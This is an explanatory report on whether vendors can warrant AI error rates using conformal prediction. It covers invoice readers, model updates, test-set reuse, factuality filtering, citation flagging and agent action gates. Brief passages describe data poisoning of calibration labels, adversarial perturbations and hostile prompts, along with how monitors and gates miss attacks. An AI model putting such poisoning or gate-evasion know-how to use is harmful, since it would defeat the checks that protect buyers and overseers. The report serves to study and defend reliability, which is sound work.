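The vendor can allow for corrupted labels if it is willing to assume a maximum number of them. To guard against ten, it uses the 960th smallest score instead of the 950th. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* found on CIFAR-10 that a few maliciously changed labels can break the ordinary guarantee, but that protecting against a few makes the answer sets only slightly larger. This protection preserves average coverage. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) aims for a stricter guarantee that applies to each answer set separately. If an attacker corrupts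 no more than a stated number of training and calibration cases, the attack cannot remove an answer from a "coverage reliable" set or add one to a "size reliable" set.

The vendor could choose the maximum by rechecking a random sample of, say, 100 labels. If all are correct, the rule of 3 gives an upper limit of about 3%, or 30 of the 999. The vendor would then use the 980th smallest score.

### Can a warranty name the attacks it covers?

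A threat model describes what an attacker can change, by how much and with what knowledge. A warranty could in principle include one, and promise a 3% error rate as long as attacks stay within it. But a radius would make a poor contractual limit, because fraudsters have no reason to respect it. Changing one pixel of a colour image from black to white moves the image by √3, or about 1.7, which is more than twice the largest radius in the table of set sizes. Changing a bank account number alters many more pixels. Qian and Xing report that the method of Gendler and co-authors lost its coverage in preliminary tests on another set of small photographs. The attack changed each colour value by up to 8/255, which is hard to see but can also add up to a distance of about 1.7 across a whole image.

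Many attacks don't alter an original input, so there is no distance to measure. A fraudster can write a false invoice from scratch, and an attacker can write a hostile prompt for a language model the same way. The certificates in the 2026 work hold only if the untouched inputs come from the same source as the calibration data and the attacker doesn't control that source. Even when an original exists, the auditor sees only the invoice that arrived, and so can't tell whether the attack stayed within the radius.

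A more practical approach is to name the information that an attacker cannot change. The invoice buyer could take bank accounts from its own supplier records, which the sender of an invoice cannot edit. The model would still have to identify the supplier, but a false account number on the invoice would have no effect. The vendor could safely warrant this part without anyone recognising an attack. It could not do the same for the amount due, which appears only on the invoice.

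A limit on the share of hostile invoices could cover the rest. If they make up at most 1% of the total, and the model misreads all of them, the error rate is at most 0.99 × 2% + 1% = 2.98%. The promise of 3% then holds against any attack. But this leaves almost no margin for chance, and with 500 invoices audited a month, the vendor would have to pay in about 42% of months. The vendor would also depend on the buyer to enforce the 1% limit, for example by accepting invoices only from known senders.

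The vendor's simplest choice is to exclude attacks, as the terms that One80 summarises do. In the example at the start of this section, the auditor can expect about 16 errors in 500 invoices, six of them on hostile invoices. If the vendor can exclude those six, the count falls to about ten and the vendor owes nothing. The payout would then depend on who decides whether a misread invoice was an attack. Some fraud-screening vendors avoid this dispute by covering attacks, refunding approved payments that turn out to be fraudulent.

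## Does a guarantee survive an update to the model?

Suppose the vendor improves the model that lists possible suppliers. The old version ranked the true supplier first on 90% of invoices, and the new one does so on 93%. The vendor keeps the old threshold, which lists every supplier with a probability of at least 12%. When the old version's first choice was wrong, the true supplier was still on the list half the time, so 5% of lists missed it. The new version gives its first choice higher probabilities. When that choice is wrong, the true supplier always falls below 12%, so 7% of lists now miss it and the product exceeds its 5% limit, even though the model is more accurate.

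The threshold came from the old version's scores on 999 invoices, and the new version's scores follow a different distribution. The same problem can arise when any other part of the system changes. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) studies services that answer questions from retrieved documents. It treats everything that determines an answer's score as one configuration, including the model, the search tool, the documents it searches, the rule for choosing candidate answers and the threshold rule. For the invoice reader, the configuration would also include the prompt, the software that converts scans to text and the list of 200 suppliers.

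Some updates change too little to matter, and the vendor can check this without labels. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, proposes measuring the share of requests on which two versions choose a different type of outcome, such as answering or abstaining. The vendor of the original single-answer invoice reader could instead measure the share of invoices that the two versions read differently. The new error rate is at most the old one plus this share. Suppose the versions disagree on 30 of 10,000 unlabelled invoices. Combined with the 20 errors in 1,000 from the original test, this gives an upper limit on the new error rate of about 3.5%, with 95% confidence. That is just above the warranted 3%, so the vendor would still need new labels.

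### Coverage can fall before accuracy

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, measured how repeated updates affect a conformal guarantee. They fine-tuned five language models, training each further on new examples from a series of tasks. Seven of the eight series were made up of classification or multiple-choice tasks. After each step, they tested the model on earlier tasks, using thresholds calibrated for 90% coverage before the update.

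On those seven series, the models lost on average 3.4 times as many percentage points of coverage as of accuracy. In the most extreme case, the coverage of Llama-3 8B fell from 92% to 61% over five tasks, while its accuracy stayed within three points of where it began. A smaller model's coverage on one task fell from 87% to 34% after training on an unrelated one, while its accuracy changed by only two points. That small change in accuracy is less striking because the task had three possible answers and the model was right only 30% of the time to begin with, about as often as guessing would be, so it had almost no accuracy to lose.

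Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the highest score, whereas coverage depends on the scores themselves. In one series of updates, the shift in the distribution of scores explained 89% of the variation in lost coverage, and the change in accuracy explained 18%. On the hardest series, Llama-3 8B still lost between 22 and 30 points of coverage with each of ten training methods designed to preserve accuracy.

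Shihab and colleagues largely prevented the loss of coverage by recalibrating after every update. They kept 200 labelled cases per task out of training and used them to recompute each task's threshold. On the same series, this cut the loss from 33.1 points to 1.8. A single threshold computed from all the tasks together left a loss of 5.6 points, because it guarantees only average coverage across tasks.

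A warranty on the overall error rate would have detected little of this damage. A system that reads invoices and refers doubtful ones to a clerk is more exposed, because it uses its confidence scores to choose which to refer. After an update, it could process many invoices itself that it should have referred, even though a routine accuracy test shows no problem.

### The same coverage with different answers

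Recalibration restores average coverage, but it can change individual answers. Sharma and Tapadiya (2026), in *Coverage Hides Churn*, studied image classifiers that can learn a new label from its name alone. With a 90% coverage target, they calibrated each classifier on half of a collection's labels, then added the other half and recalibrated. They tested eleven settings across five image collections and two models, with five random splits of the labels in each setting.

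Recalibrating kept the coverage guarantee, but on 53% to 90% of new images, at least one of the original labels entered or left the answer set. Most of these changes were removals. Depending on the setting, 12% to 53% of the original labels that had been in the sets dropped out. The model and the images stayed the same. The scores changed because they compare each label with an average over all labels, which the new labels changed.

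These percentages are high partly because each image had at least 50 original labels, and one change was enough to count an image as affected. Some of the changes came from random tie-breaking, but when Sharma and Tapadiya held the random draws fixed in three settings, 68% to 79% of images were still affected.

An alternative, PrefixCP, scores each label against the list that existed when that label was added. It changed no original decision in any of the 55 runs and kept a valid coverage guarantee for each label, but its answer sets were longer, averaging 12.2 labels instead of 11.0 on one collection of food photographs. PrefixCP works only if the model itself stays the same.

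Suppose the invoice buyer sends every invoice with Acme on its list of possible suppliers to a particular clerk. If the vendor adds 50 suppliers and recalibrates, Acme may drop off some of the lists and those invoices will no longer reach the clerk, yet the vendor would not have breached a 5% limit on misses. A buyer with rules like this needs a separate limit on how many decisions an update may change. The parties can check that limit by running both versions of the model on the same unlabelled invoices.

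### Recalibrating in the right order

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, set out a safe order for updating a model that screens emails, and Dubey and Huo require much the same. For the supplier lists, it would work as follows:

1. The vendor finishes the update, using its own development data, and freezes every part of the system.
2. It draws fresh invoices at random from current use, and people label them. Nobody may have used these invoices to train the new version or to choose it.
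3. It runs the frozen version on the fresh invoices and computes a new threshold from the scores.
4. It computes an upper limit on the miss rate at the agreed level of confidence. With 999 invoices and the 950th smallest score as the threshold, this limit is 6.2% at 95% confidence.
5. If the limit is acceptable, the vendor deploys exactly the version that it froze. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

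Dubey and Huo show what happens if a vendor skips the fresh calibration. They set a target miss rate of 10% and replaced a language model with one about a third of its size. The new model missed 9.9% of the time on average when they calibrated it on fresh data, but 16.4% when they used a threshold calculated from the old model's scores.

The vendor can label fewer new invoices by using ones that the monthly auditor has already labelled, provided that its developers haven't seen them. It can also rescore old calibration cases with the new version, as Shihab and colleagues did. This works as long as invoices have not changed and the developers didn't use the old cases to design the update.

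### Reusing the test set

Developers could easily break that last condition by writing a special rule for each of the 20 invoices that the reader got wrong in the original test. The next version would make no errors on the same 1,000 invoices, and the exact binomial bound would fall from 2.9% to 0.3%, but the error rate on new invoices would still be about 2%.

This can happen without cheating, because keeping only the changes that improve the test score also favours lucky results. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to reuse a test set safely. Several of them work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has to decide how makers of medical devices may update their software.

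After each test, the developers learn only whether the update passed, not its score or which cases it got wrong. Their next update can then depend on the test set only through the record of passes and failures. Over twelve updates, the possible records lead to at most 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 different versions that the developers might submit. A Bonferroni correction for all 4,095 keeps the chance of approving any bad version within the agreed limit.

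That is very strict, so Feng and colleagues also let the vendor transfer a successful update's share of the permitted error probability to later updates. A vendor that expects every update to pass can test each one at the full 5% level until one fails, as Learn Then Test does with an ordered list of settings.

### Twelve updates in a year

Even with a fresh test set for each update, the chance of wrongly passing at least one version grows with the number of updates. Suppose the vendor updates the single-answer invoice reader every month and tests each version on 1,000 new invoices. At 95% confidence, a version passes if it makes at most 20 errors. A version with a true error rate just above 3% has a 3.3% chance of passing by luck. If all twelve versions are that bad, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.967¹², or about 33%.

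To keep the chance for the whole year within 5%, the vendor can use the Bonferroni correction and give each update an equal share of 5% ÷ 12, or 0.42%. If it doesn't know how many updates there will be, Dubey and Huo suggest shares that shrink. Update number r gets

6 × 5% / (π²r²)

and the shares never add up to more than 5%, however many updates follow.

| Rule for each update | Permitted error probability | Errors allowed in 1,000 | Chance that a 2% version passes |
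|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh invoices, no division | 5% | 20 | 56% |
| Fresh invoices, equal shares | 0.42% | 16 | 22% |
| Fresh invoices, shrinking shares | 3.0% for the first, 0.02% for the twelfth | 19 for the first, 12 for the twelfth | 47% for the first, 4% for the twelfth |
| One reused test set, all 4,095 versions | 0.0012% | 9 | 0.5% |

If the 5% is divided equally among the updates, an update that is as good as the original model fails a test on 1,000 invoices about four times in five. For a 90% chance of passing, the vendor needs about 4,000 fresh invoices per update, or 48,000 a year. Without dividing the 5%, it would need about 2,200 per update. The monthly audit provides only 6,000 labelled invoices a year, so updating two or three times a year would make more sense than updating every month.

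The vendor must also count failed attempts. If it calibrates a version, dislikes the result and tries again with new invoices, each attempt uses up a share.

Comparing each update only with the one before is also risky. If every update may be up to 0.2 percentage points worse than its predecessor, an error rate of 2% can reach 4.4% after twelve updates. Medical statisticians call this gradual decline "bio-creep". It occurred regularly in the simulations in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) when the approval rule did not control its own error rate. Testing each version against the fixed 3% limit avoids it. But *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the available methods for controlling errors over a series of updates assumed data from the same distribution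 throughout. If the buyer's suppliers have changed, invoices collected in January may be a poor test of a December version.

### One alarm for many versions

Certified adaptive refresh combines recalibration with an alarm that keeps running through every update. The operator may change the model, documents or threshold as often as it likes. For each new configuration, the operator draws fresh calibration cases and computes an upper limit on the miss rate, called the allowance. It must fix each configuration and its allowance before the next question arrives.

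The alarm works like a series of bets that misses exceed the allowance. The score starts at 1, and after each labelled case the operator multiplies it by

1 + λ(M − b)

where M is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, b is the allowance, and λ is a stake chosen before the case arrives. Statisticians call a running score of this kind an e-process. With an allowance of 7.2% and a stake of 1, a miss multiplies the score by 1.93 and a hit multiplies it by 0.93. If the true miss rate is at or below the allowance, the score does not grow on average, so a high score is evidence of too many misses.

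Suppose the vendor accepts a 2.5% chance that any of its allowances is too low, and a 2.5% chance that the score sets off a false alarm by luck. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 1 ÷ 0.025 = 40. Dubey and Huo prove that the chance of a false alarm over the product's whole life is at most 5%, however often anyone checks the score or updates the system. By comparison, the chance of an undeserved payout in the monthly invoice audit was 44% in a single year.

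The score must carry over when the model is updated. In a simulation with an update every 100 questions and a miss rate four percentage points above the allowance, the continuous score raised the alarm in 99.9% of runs. Two valid methods that restarted after each update raised it in 0.6% and 4.5% of runs. A contract that restarts the score at every update would therefore let a vendor who updates often sell a model that exceeds the allowance, with almost no risk of an alarm.

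The method assumes that someone supplies the right answer for each case it bets on, and that the possible answers form a finite list. Each allowance also assumes that the questions in use resemble the calibration questions until the next update. If the questions in use change and misses rise above the allowance, the alarm is meant to sound. In tests on simulated streams of multiple-choice questions, it sounded within 5,000 questions in all 210 cases where a shift had pushed misses above the allowance, and in none of the 222 cases without a harmful shift.

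The buyer gets something weaker than a promise of the target miss rate. For the supplier lists, the target is 5%, but with 999 fresh invoices for each of twelve updates the allowance is 7.2%, and the alarm isn't meant to react to rates in between. The gap is much larger with small calibration sets. When Dubey and Huo swapped models in their experiment, 100 calibration cases gave an allowance of 17.5%, so even the average miss rate of 16.4% under the outdated threshold would not have counted as a breach.

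### Limiting how far a new version departs from the old

Another approach is to limit how much the new version can differ from the old one, instead of testing it separately. If no answer becomes more than one and a half times as likely as it was under the old version, an error rate of 2% can rise to at most 3%. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this kind of limit and uses labelled data to work out how far it can be relaxed. In the title, "policy" means a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation.

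The method needs an old policy whose risk is already within the limit, and labelled results from its use. It caps each action's probability under the new policy at β times its probability under the old one, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A small β keeps the system close to the old policy, and a large one lets it follow the new policy. To choose β, the method reweights the old results by how much more or less likely each action would become under the capped policy, as in the correction for covariate shift. It raises β step by step and stops before the weighted average loss, with an allowance for the unseen case, exceeds the limit. The system can then apply the capped policy by generating actions and rejecting some of them at random.

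The expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where α is the limit, B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures how much the choice of β depends on any single calibration case. The guarantee is an average over situations and calibration sets, and it requires that the mix of situations stay the same. The vendor must also be able to calculate the probability of each action under both policies. The exact weights are too expensive to compute in practice, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them.

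In experiments, the method kept violations close to the chosen limits. In an artificial task modelled on protein design, a language model that proposed sequences of symbols broke the rules more than 80% of the time without the method. But the limits tested were far looser than those in a typical warranty. One experiment allowed violations in 20% of cases, and in the sequence task the model performed better with the method than without it only when the limit was above 60%.

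The method suits systems that choose among several outputs at random, as language models usually do. It would not help with an invoice reader that always gives the same reading for the same invoice. If the new version changes a reading, the probability of the new reading goes from 0 to 1, and no finite β allows that.

### Changes that the vendor does not make

Many vendors build their products on another company's language model, which that company can change without telling anyone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) spent more than four months tracking 189 API endpoints, the online addresses through which customers reach a model. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next words.

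The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a product that relies on one endpoint has about a 58% chance of at least one change in a year. They detected no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but the rate at Fireworks, which hosts other companies' models, was 2.2 a year. No provider confirmed a specific change, although one said that it made changes regularly. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, so some of these changes may have had no effect on error rates.

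Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through a popular gateway reveal these probabilities. Conformal policy control can't be used with the others either, unless the vendor can estimate the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's text output. The method looks for inputs on which the model is almost evenly split between two answers, since a tiny change in the model can change which answer it favours.

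Providers also document some changes openly. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but many customers use a general name that points to whichever version is current. One such name, "deepseek-chat", covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. A fixed version name is safer, but it does not prove that the provider is still serving the model the vendor tested. The provider may also change safety filters or other parts around the model.

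Providers also retire old versions, which forces vendors to update on a date they did not choose. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, while Amazon's service listed it until September, 143 days later. A vendor using Anthropic's API would have had to certify a replacement by April or sell an uncertified product.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends automatic checks that block a provider's update until it meets the customer's standards. Blocking an update works only while the old version is still available. A vendor has more control if it runs a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. Otherwise, the contract should specify who bears the risk. According to One80's summary, Armilla's terms exclude failures caused by the vendor's own modifications, but that exclusion doesn't clearly cover changes by the vendor's supplier.

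### Change plans agreed in advance

Medical device regulators have faced the same problem, because a company that had to seek approval for every update would rarely improve its software. The FDA addresses this with a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). The FDA reviews the plan together with the original device, and the company can then make the listed changes without a new application. The guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

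Most devices do not have such a plan yet. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 AI devices the agency authorised in 2024 had one. The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for changes the provider defined during the first assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not specify how detailed that definition must be.

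*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve under one of these plans. Fibresolve analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a serious lung disease. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the system uses version 1 when these are missing. The plan required the new version to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it clears). It also required both measures to be no more than ten percentage points lower than in version 1.

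The company tested both versions on the same 300 patients. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, meaning version 2 detected three more of the 83 patients with the disease, and specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. The data are consistent with a loss of sensitivity of up to about one percentage point, but not with a loss of ten. The same patients had already been used to validate version 1, so they were not a fresh test set. The bias from one reuse is probably small, because the plan fixed the targets in advance and none of the patients were in the training data. It would be a more serious concern if the company also tested versions 3 and 4 on these patients.

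A warranty could include a plan of the same kind. The invoice vendor might list retraining on new invoices and adding suppliers as permitted changes, promise to test each change on 4,000 fresh labelled invoices, and agree to keep the old version running if the new one fails the test. Cover would continue through any listed change that passes, while other changes would need the insurer's or the buyer's consent. The vendor cannot make such promises about a model that its API provider may change without notice.

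## Can the open-ended output of language models and agents be warranted in this way?

Suppose the vendor adds an assistant to the invoice reader. Staff type questions such as "Why is Acme's March bill higher than February's?", and a language model searches the buyer's invoices and contracts and answers in a few sentences. Each invoice field has one correct reading, but this question has many acceptable answers and many partly wrong ones. Before anyone can measure an error rate, the parties must agree on what to count, which mistakes matter and which questions the warranty covers.

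### What to count

Suppose the vendor tests the assistant on 1,000 answers with five claims each, and 50 of the 5,000 claims are false. The error rate per claim is 1%. If the false claims fall in 50 different answers, 5% of answers contain a mistake. If staff ask four questions per conversation and each mistake falls in a different conversation, 20% of conversations contain one. The vendor would prefer to warrant the rate per claim, which is the lowest of the three and the easiest to reduce without correcting any mistakes. If the assistant adds five obvious truths to every answer, such as the invoice number and the date, the rate per claim falls to 0.5%, but 50 answers still contain a mistake.

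The definition of an error is just as flexible. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) counted subjective statements as correct, while *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) accepted only claims that the evidence supports and treated irrelevant claims as errors. Professional fact-checking organisations also use different rating scales, with no agreed way to convert between them, according to *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking. None of the 121 works it reviewed formally specifies how to put a claim into checkable form. "Acme's bill rose by 10%" might be true before tax and false after it, so the contract needs written rules for such cases.

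The choice of checker matters too. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automated checkers on the same AI-written answers. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%, largely because the strict checkers also rejected good citations.

Finally, the error rate depends on the questions. Rehman and Yeh tested GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, on 60 questions from each of three collections. The evidence supported every claim in 85% of its answers to trivia questions, but in only 65% of its answers to questions that people had typed into Google. A vendor could limit its warranty to questions about the buyer's own invoices, which it can sample. Conversations are harder to sample because each question depends on the previous answer, so a fixed list of test questions won't reproduce the conversations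 that staff have with a new version of the assistant.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto introduced, applies split conformal prediction to free text. With 999 calibration questions and a 5% error level, it works as follows:

1. The language model answers each question, and a second prompt splits each answer into separate claims.
2. A scoring method rates how likely each claim is to be true. One method generates five more answers to the same question and counts how many of them contain the claim.
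3. People mark each claim as true or false. For each question, the vendor records the highest score that any false claim received, or the lowest possible score if there were no false claims.
4. The vendor takes the 950th smallest of these 999 scores as the threshold, as for the supplier lists.
5. For each new question, the system deletes every claim that scores at or below the threshold and turns the rest into an answer.

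A false claim can survive filtering only if it scores above the threshold. By the usual ranking argument, at most 5% of new questions get an answer that still contains at least one false claim after filtering. This bound is an average over questions and calibration sets. The guarantee also assumes that people label the claims correctly and that the final rewriting adds nothing.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 questions from each of three collections. Without filtering, at most 30% of its short biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept about half of the claims. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, it removed his date of birth and some award nominations but kept the description of his career. On questions from Google searches, filtering removed a quarter of the claims and raised the share of fully correct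 answers by about 15 percentage points. On maths problems, it achieved a similar gain by removing only about a tenth of the claims.

### When nothing is left

An empty answer contains no false claims, so the method counts it as correct. The measured success rate is

P(correct) = P(empty) + P(not empty) × P(correct, given not empty)

Suppose the filter empties 80% of answers, and a quarter of the rest contain a false claim. Empty answers count as successes, so the success rate is 80% + 20% × 75% = 95%. The vendor could truthfully warrant a 5% error rate, although one in four of the non-empty answers that staff see contains a false claim.

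Real systems can meet a target largely by deleting whole answers. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, filtered the answers of models that search Wikipedia in up to three rounds. With a 95% target, GPT-4o-mini's success rate on the Google questions was 96.4%, counting empty answers as successes. Only 9.7% of its answers had any text left, and about 28% of those still contained an unsupported claim.

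GPT-6 Luna did better in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, where the model itself decided whether to search again, but the filter still deleted most of its output at the 95% target:

| Questions | Fully supported answers, no filter | Answers with text left, 90% target | Fully supported among those | Answers with text left, 95% target | Fully supported among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
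| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 85% | 74% | 89% | 51% | 96% |
| Multi-document (HotpotQA) | 81% | 80% | 89% | 36% | 95% |
| Google searches (Natural Questions) | 65% | 51% | 85% | 17% | 89% |

A better set-up would probably delete less. Each calibration set had only 30 questions, so the 95% threshold was the highest score in the set, and one unusual false claim could determine it. The scores were also crude. They measured how closely a claim resembled a retrieved document, and a false claim about the right topic can resemble the document closely.

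Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, propose checking whether a filtered answer still contains enough correct information to answer the question. A warranty could set a minimum for this, like the minimum share of invoices answered in the invoice warranty.

They also found that the guarantee depends heavily on how well the calibration data match the output being filtered. When they calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and then filtered the output of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the success rate could fall below the target, most clearly on maths problems. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought the success rate back to the target but left many more answers empty.

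A limit on the error rate among the answers that staff receive would be more useful to the buyer. The vendor can promise this by letting the assistant abstain from whole questions, as the invoice reader did with doubtful invoices. The vendor then computes the exact binomial bound from only the questions the assistant answers, so empty answers can't improve it.

### Flagging unsupported citations

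A system can also keep doubtful claims and flag them for a person to check. Goo and colleagues did this for citations in AI-written summaries of scientific papers. A small language model scored how well each cited passage supported the claim, and the system flagged every citation that scored at or below a threshold. They set the threshold using the scores of citations known to be unsupported, to catch at least 90% of such citations. The guarantee limits how often an unsupported citation goes unflagged. It doesn't limit how many good citations are flagged, and the method doesn't check whether the cited paper is right.

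Each of the 1,375 unsupported pairs in the calibration set matched a claim with an irrelevant passage from the same paper. The system caught 90% of held-out pairs of this kind, as promised. Goo and colleagues then tried 71 harder cases from another collection, whose passages were about the right subject but contradicted the claim. With the same threshold of 0.42, the system caught only 37% of them. The average score was 0.20 for pairs with irrelevant passages and 0.50 for those with contradictory ones, so most of the contradictory ones passed.

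Catching 90% of the hard cases required a threshold of 0.83. At the old threshold, the system had flagged about 3% of citations from the AI research tool OpenScholar and 6% from another, PaperQA2. At the new one, it flagged about 46%. In a review with 1,000 citations, 50 of them unsupported, a 90% catch rate leaves five undetected and a 37% catch rate leaves about 31. If the unsupported citations are all of the hard kind, leaving only five undetected means people have to check about 460 citations instead of 30 to 60.

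These hard cases are close to the worst that a system would meet, as Goo and colleagues acknowledge, so a real system would probably fall somewhere in between. They recommend recalibrating on at least 200 flagged citations from the system in use. But a sample of flagged citations leaves out the unsupported ones that were missed, which matter most. A random sample would include them, but if 5% of citations are unsupported, someone would have to check about 4,000 to find 200.

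### Asking the same question ten times

A vendor can also use repeated sampling to certify a system whose inner workings it can't see. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) asked a model each question ten times, grouped the matching answers and ranked them by frequency. For each calibration question, he recorded the rank of the first acceptable answer. These ranks determine how many of the top answers the system must return for each new question. If the model produces fewer different answers than that, the system adds a warning that the right answer may be missing.

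The guarantee limits how often the system makes a silent miss, returning neither an acceptable answer nor a warning. With a 10% limit, silent misses occurred on at most 7.6% of questions across 15 combinations of model and benchmark. But on three of the five benchmarks, GPT-4.1 had to return its top two answers. When all ten of its attempts at a question agreed, there was no second answer, so the system returned a warning in its place. As a result, the warning appeared on 72% to 90% of questions, including many that the model had answered correctly.

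Mouzouni's "reliability level" is more useful for a warranty. It estimates how often a model's most frequent answer is acceptable, and ranged from 66.5% for a small model on a multiple-choice exam to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on a test of common misconceptions. GPT-4.1 graded its own answers on that test, so its 94.6% on school maths, which has an answer key, is better evidence. These estimates can easily be too high, so a vendor should base its promise on the 95% lower limits, which were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points lower.

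Despite the title, the experiments covered only single questions and answers, and each result applies to one model with one set of settings. Mouzouni also points out that more samples make a consistently wrong answer look more certain. Repeating an agent's work requires a test copy of its environment, because the vendor can't repeat real actions, such as paying a supplier, ten times.

### False alarms and missed harms

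An agent can do damage before anyone reads its output, so a vendor may want a gate that stops suspicious actions. ConformalGuard, from Bista and colleagues, is a gate of this kind for emails. A model scores how suspicious each email looks, and the system compares the score with those of n legitimate calibration emails:

p = (1 + number of legitimate emails that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

The system clears the email if p is above 10%, sends it to an analyst or a specialist if p is between 0.5% and 10%, and blocks it automatically if p is 0.5% or below. With 2,000 calibration emails, it blocks an email if at most nine legitimate ones score at least as high. The same rule could hold back an agent's payments.

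This method limits how often the system interferes with legitimate emails, but not how often it misses attacks, because the calibration set contains no attacks. A gate that never blocked anything would therefore satisfy the guarantee.

Bista and colleagues set a 1% limit on false alarms in their experiments. For Claude Sonnet 4, the method cut the false-alarm rate from 4.0% to 0.8%, but it also cut the share of phishing and spam caught from 94% to 88%. For GPT-4o, false alarms fell from 1.5% to 0.1%, and the share caught fell from 89% to 56%. GPT-4o gave only ten different scores, so the method couldn't choose a threshold that came closer to 1%. Averaging three runs produced finer scores and raised the share caught to 73%. A buyer with a warranty on false alarms alone would have no claim for the 44% of phishing and spam that GPT-4o missed with a single run.

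*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) limits the harm more directly. A main model scores a list of possible actions. If one action is far enough ahead, the system takes it. Otherwise, a more cautious "guardian", which can be another model or a person, chooses among the leading actions. Conformal risk control sets the required lead so that the average loss stays within a limit. The loss is the guardian's highest score for any action on the list minus its highest score for any of the leading actions. If the guardian gives a harmful payment a high score, that harm doesn't count towards the loss.

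To limit missed harms, a vendor could calibrate on labelled harmful actions, as Goo and colleagues did with unsupported citations. The guarantee would then hold only for harmful actions like those in the calibration set.

### Twenty steps in one task

Suppose the vendor now sells an agent that takes each invoice from arrival to payment in 20 steps, such as finding the order, checking the contract and emailing the supplier. Each step has a 1% error rate. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a task is

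1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

To keep this at 3%, the error rate per step would have to be about 0.15%.

In practice, the steps depend on one another. An agent that picks the wrong supplier at the second step will probably check the wrong contract at the fifth and email the wrong person at the ninth. A 1% error rate at each of 20 steps therefore doesn't determine the share of tasks with an error, which could be anywhere from 1%, if the errors all fall in the same tasks, to 20%, if no task has more than one.

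Dependence between steps also undermines calibration. Suppose the vendor tests the contract check on a set of invoices, giving it the correct supplier each time. In use, an earlier mistake sometimes gives the check the wrong supplier. The check's inputs in use are then not exchangeable with its test inputs, even if the invoices are.

Treating the whole task as one case avoids both problems. In the GPT-6 Luna experiment, the agent's later searches depended on what it had already found. But Rehman and Yeh calibrated on complete questions, each with all its searches and its final answer, so only the questions had to be exchangeable. This works only if the agent starts each task afresh. If it keeps notes from earlier tasks, its performance may change over time, and the tasks would then no longer be exchangeable.

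The whole task is also closer to what the buyer is paying for. An agent can recover from a poor search and still pay the right amount. It can also get every step it takes right but leave out one it should have taken.

The disadvantage is that each task counts as only one case. Counting steps instead doesn't reduce the upper limit on the error rate per task, even if the steps are independent. Suppose the vendor tests 100 tasks of 20 steps each and finds no errors. The rule of 3 gives an upper limit of about 3% per task, or 0.15% per step. An error rate of 0.15% per step comes to about 3% over a 20-step task.

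To warrant a 3% failure rate per task, the vendor needs to find at most 20 failures in 1,000 cases, as with the invoice reader. Checking that many tasks at half an hour each takes 500 hours, compared with about 17 hours for invoices at one minute each.

A vendor could make only a much looser promise about an agent that fails 18% of the time. With 180 failures in 1,000 test tasks, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 20%. Suppose the vendor warrants a failure rate of at most 20% and an auditor checks 50 tasks a month, which takes 25 hours. The vendor will then have to pay in about 28% of months, even though its agent is slightly better than promised.

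The parties can reduce this cost by defining success as an outcome that is quick to check. Mouzouni's programming benchmark, for example, ran each program against a set of tests. For the invoice agent, success could mean that the right amount reached the right account once and on time. An auditor could check that against the invoice, the supplier records and the bank statement without retracing the agent's 20 steps.

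## Which monitoring can show that a warranted error rate has been exceeded?

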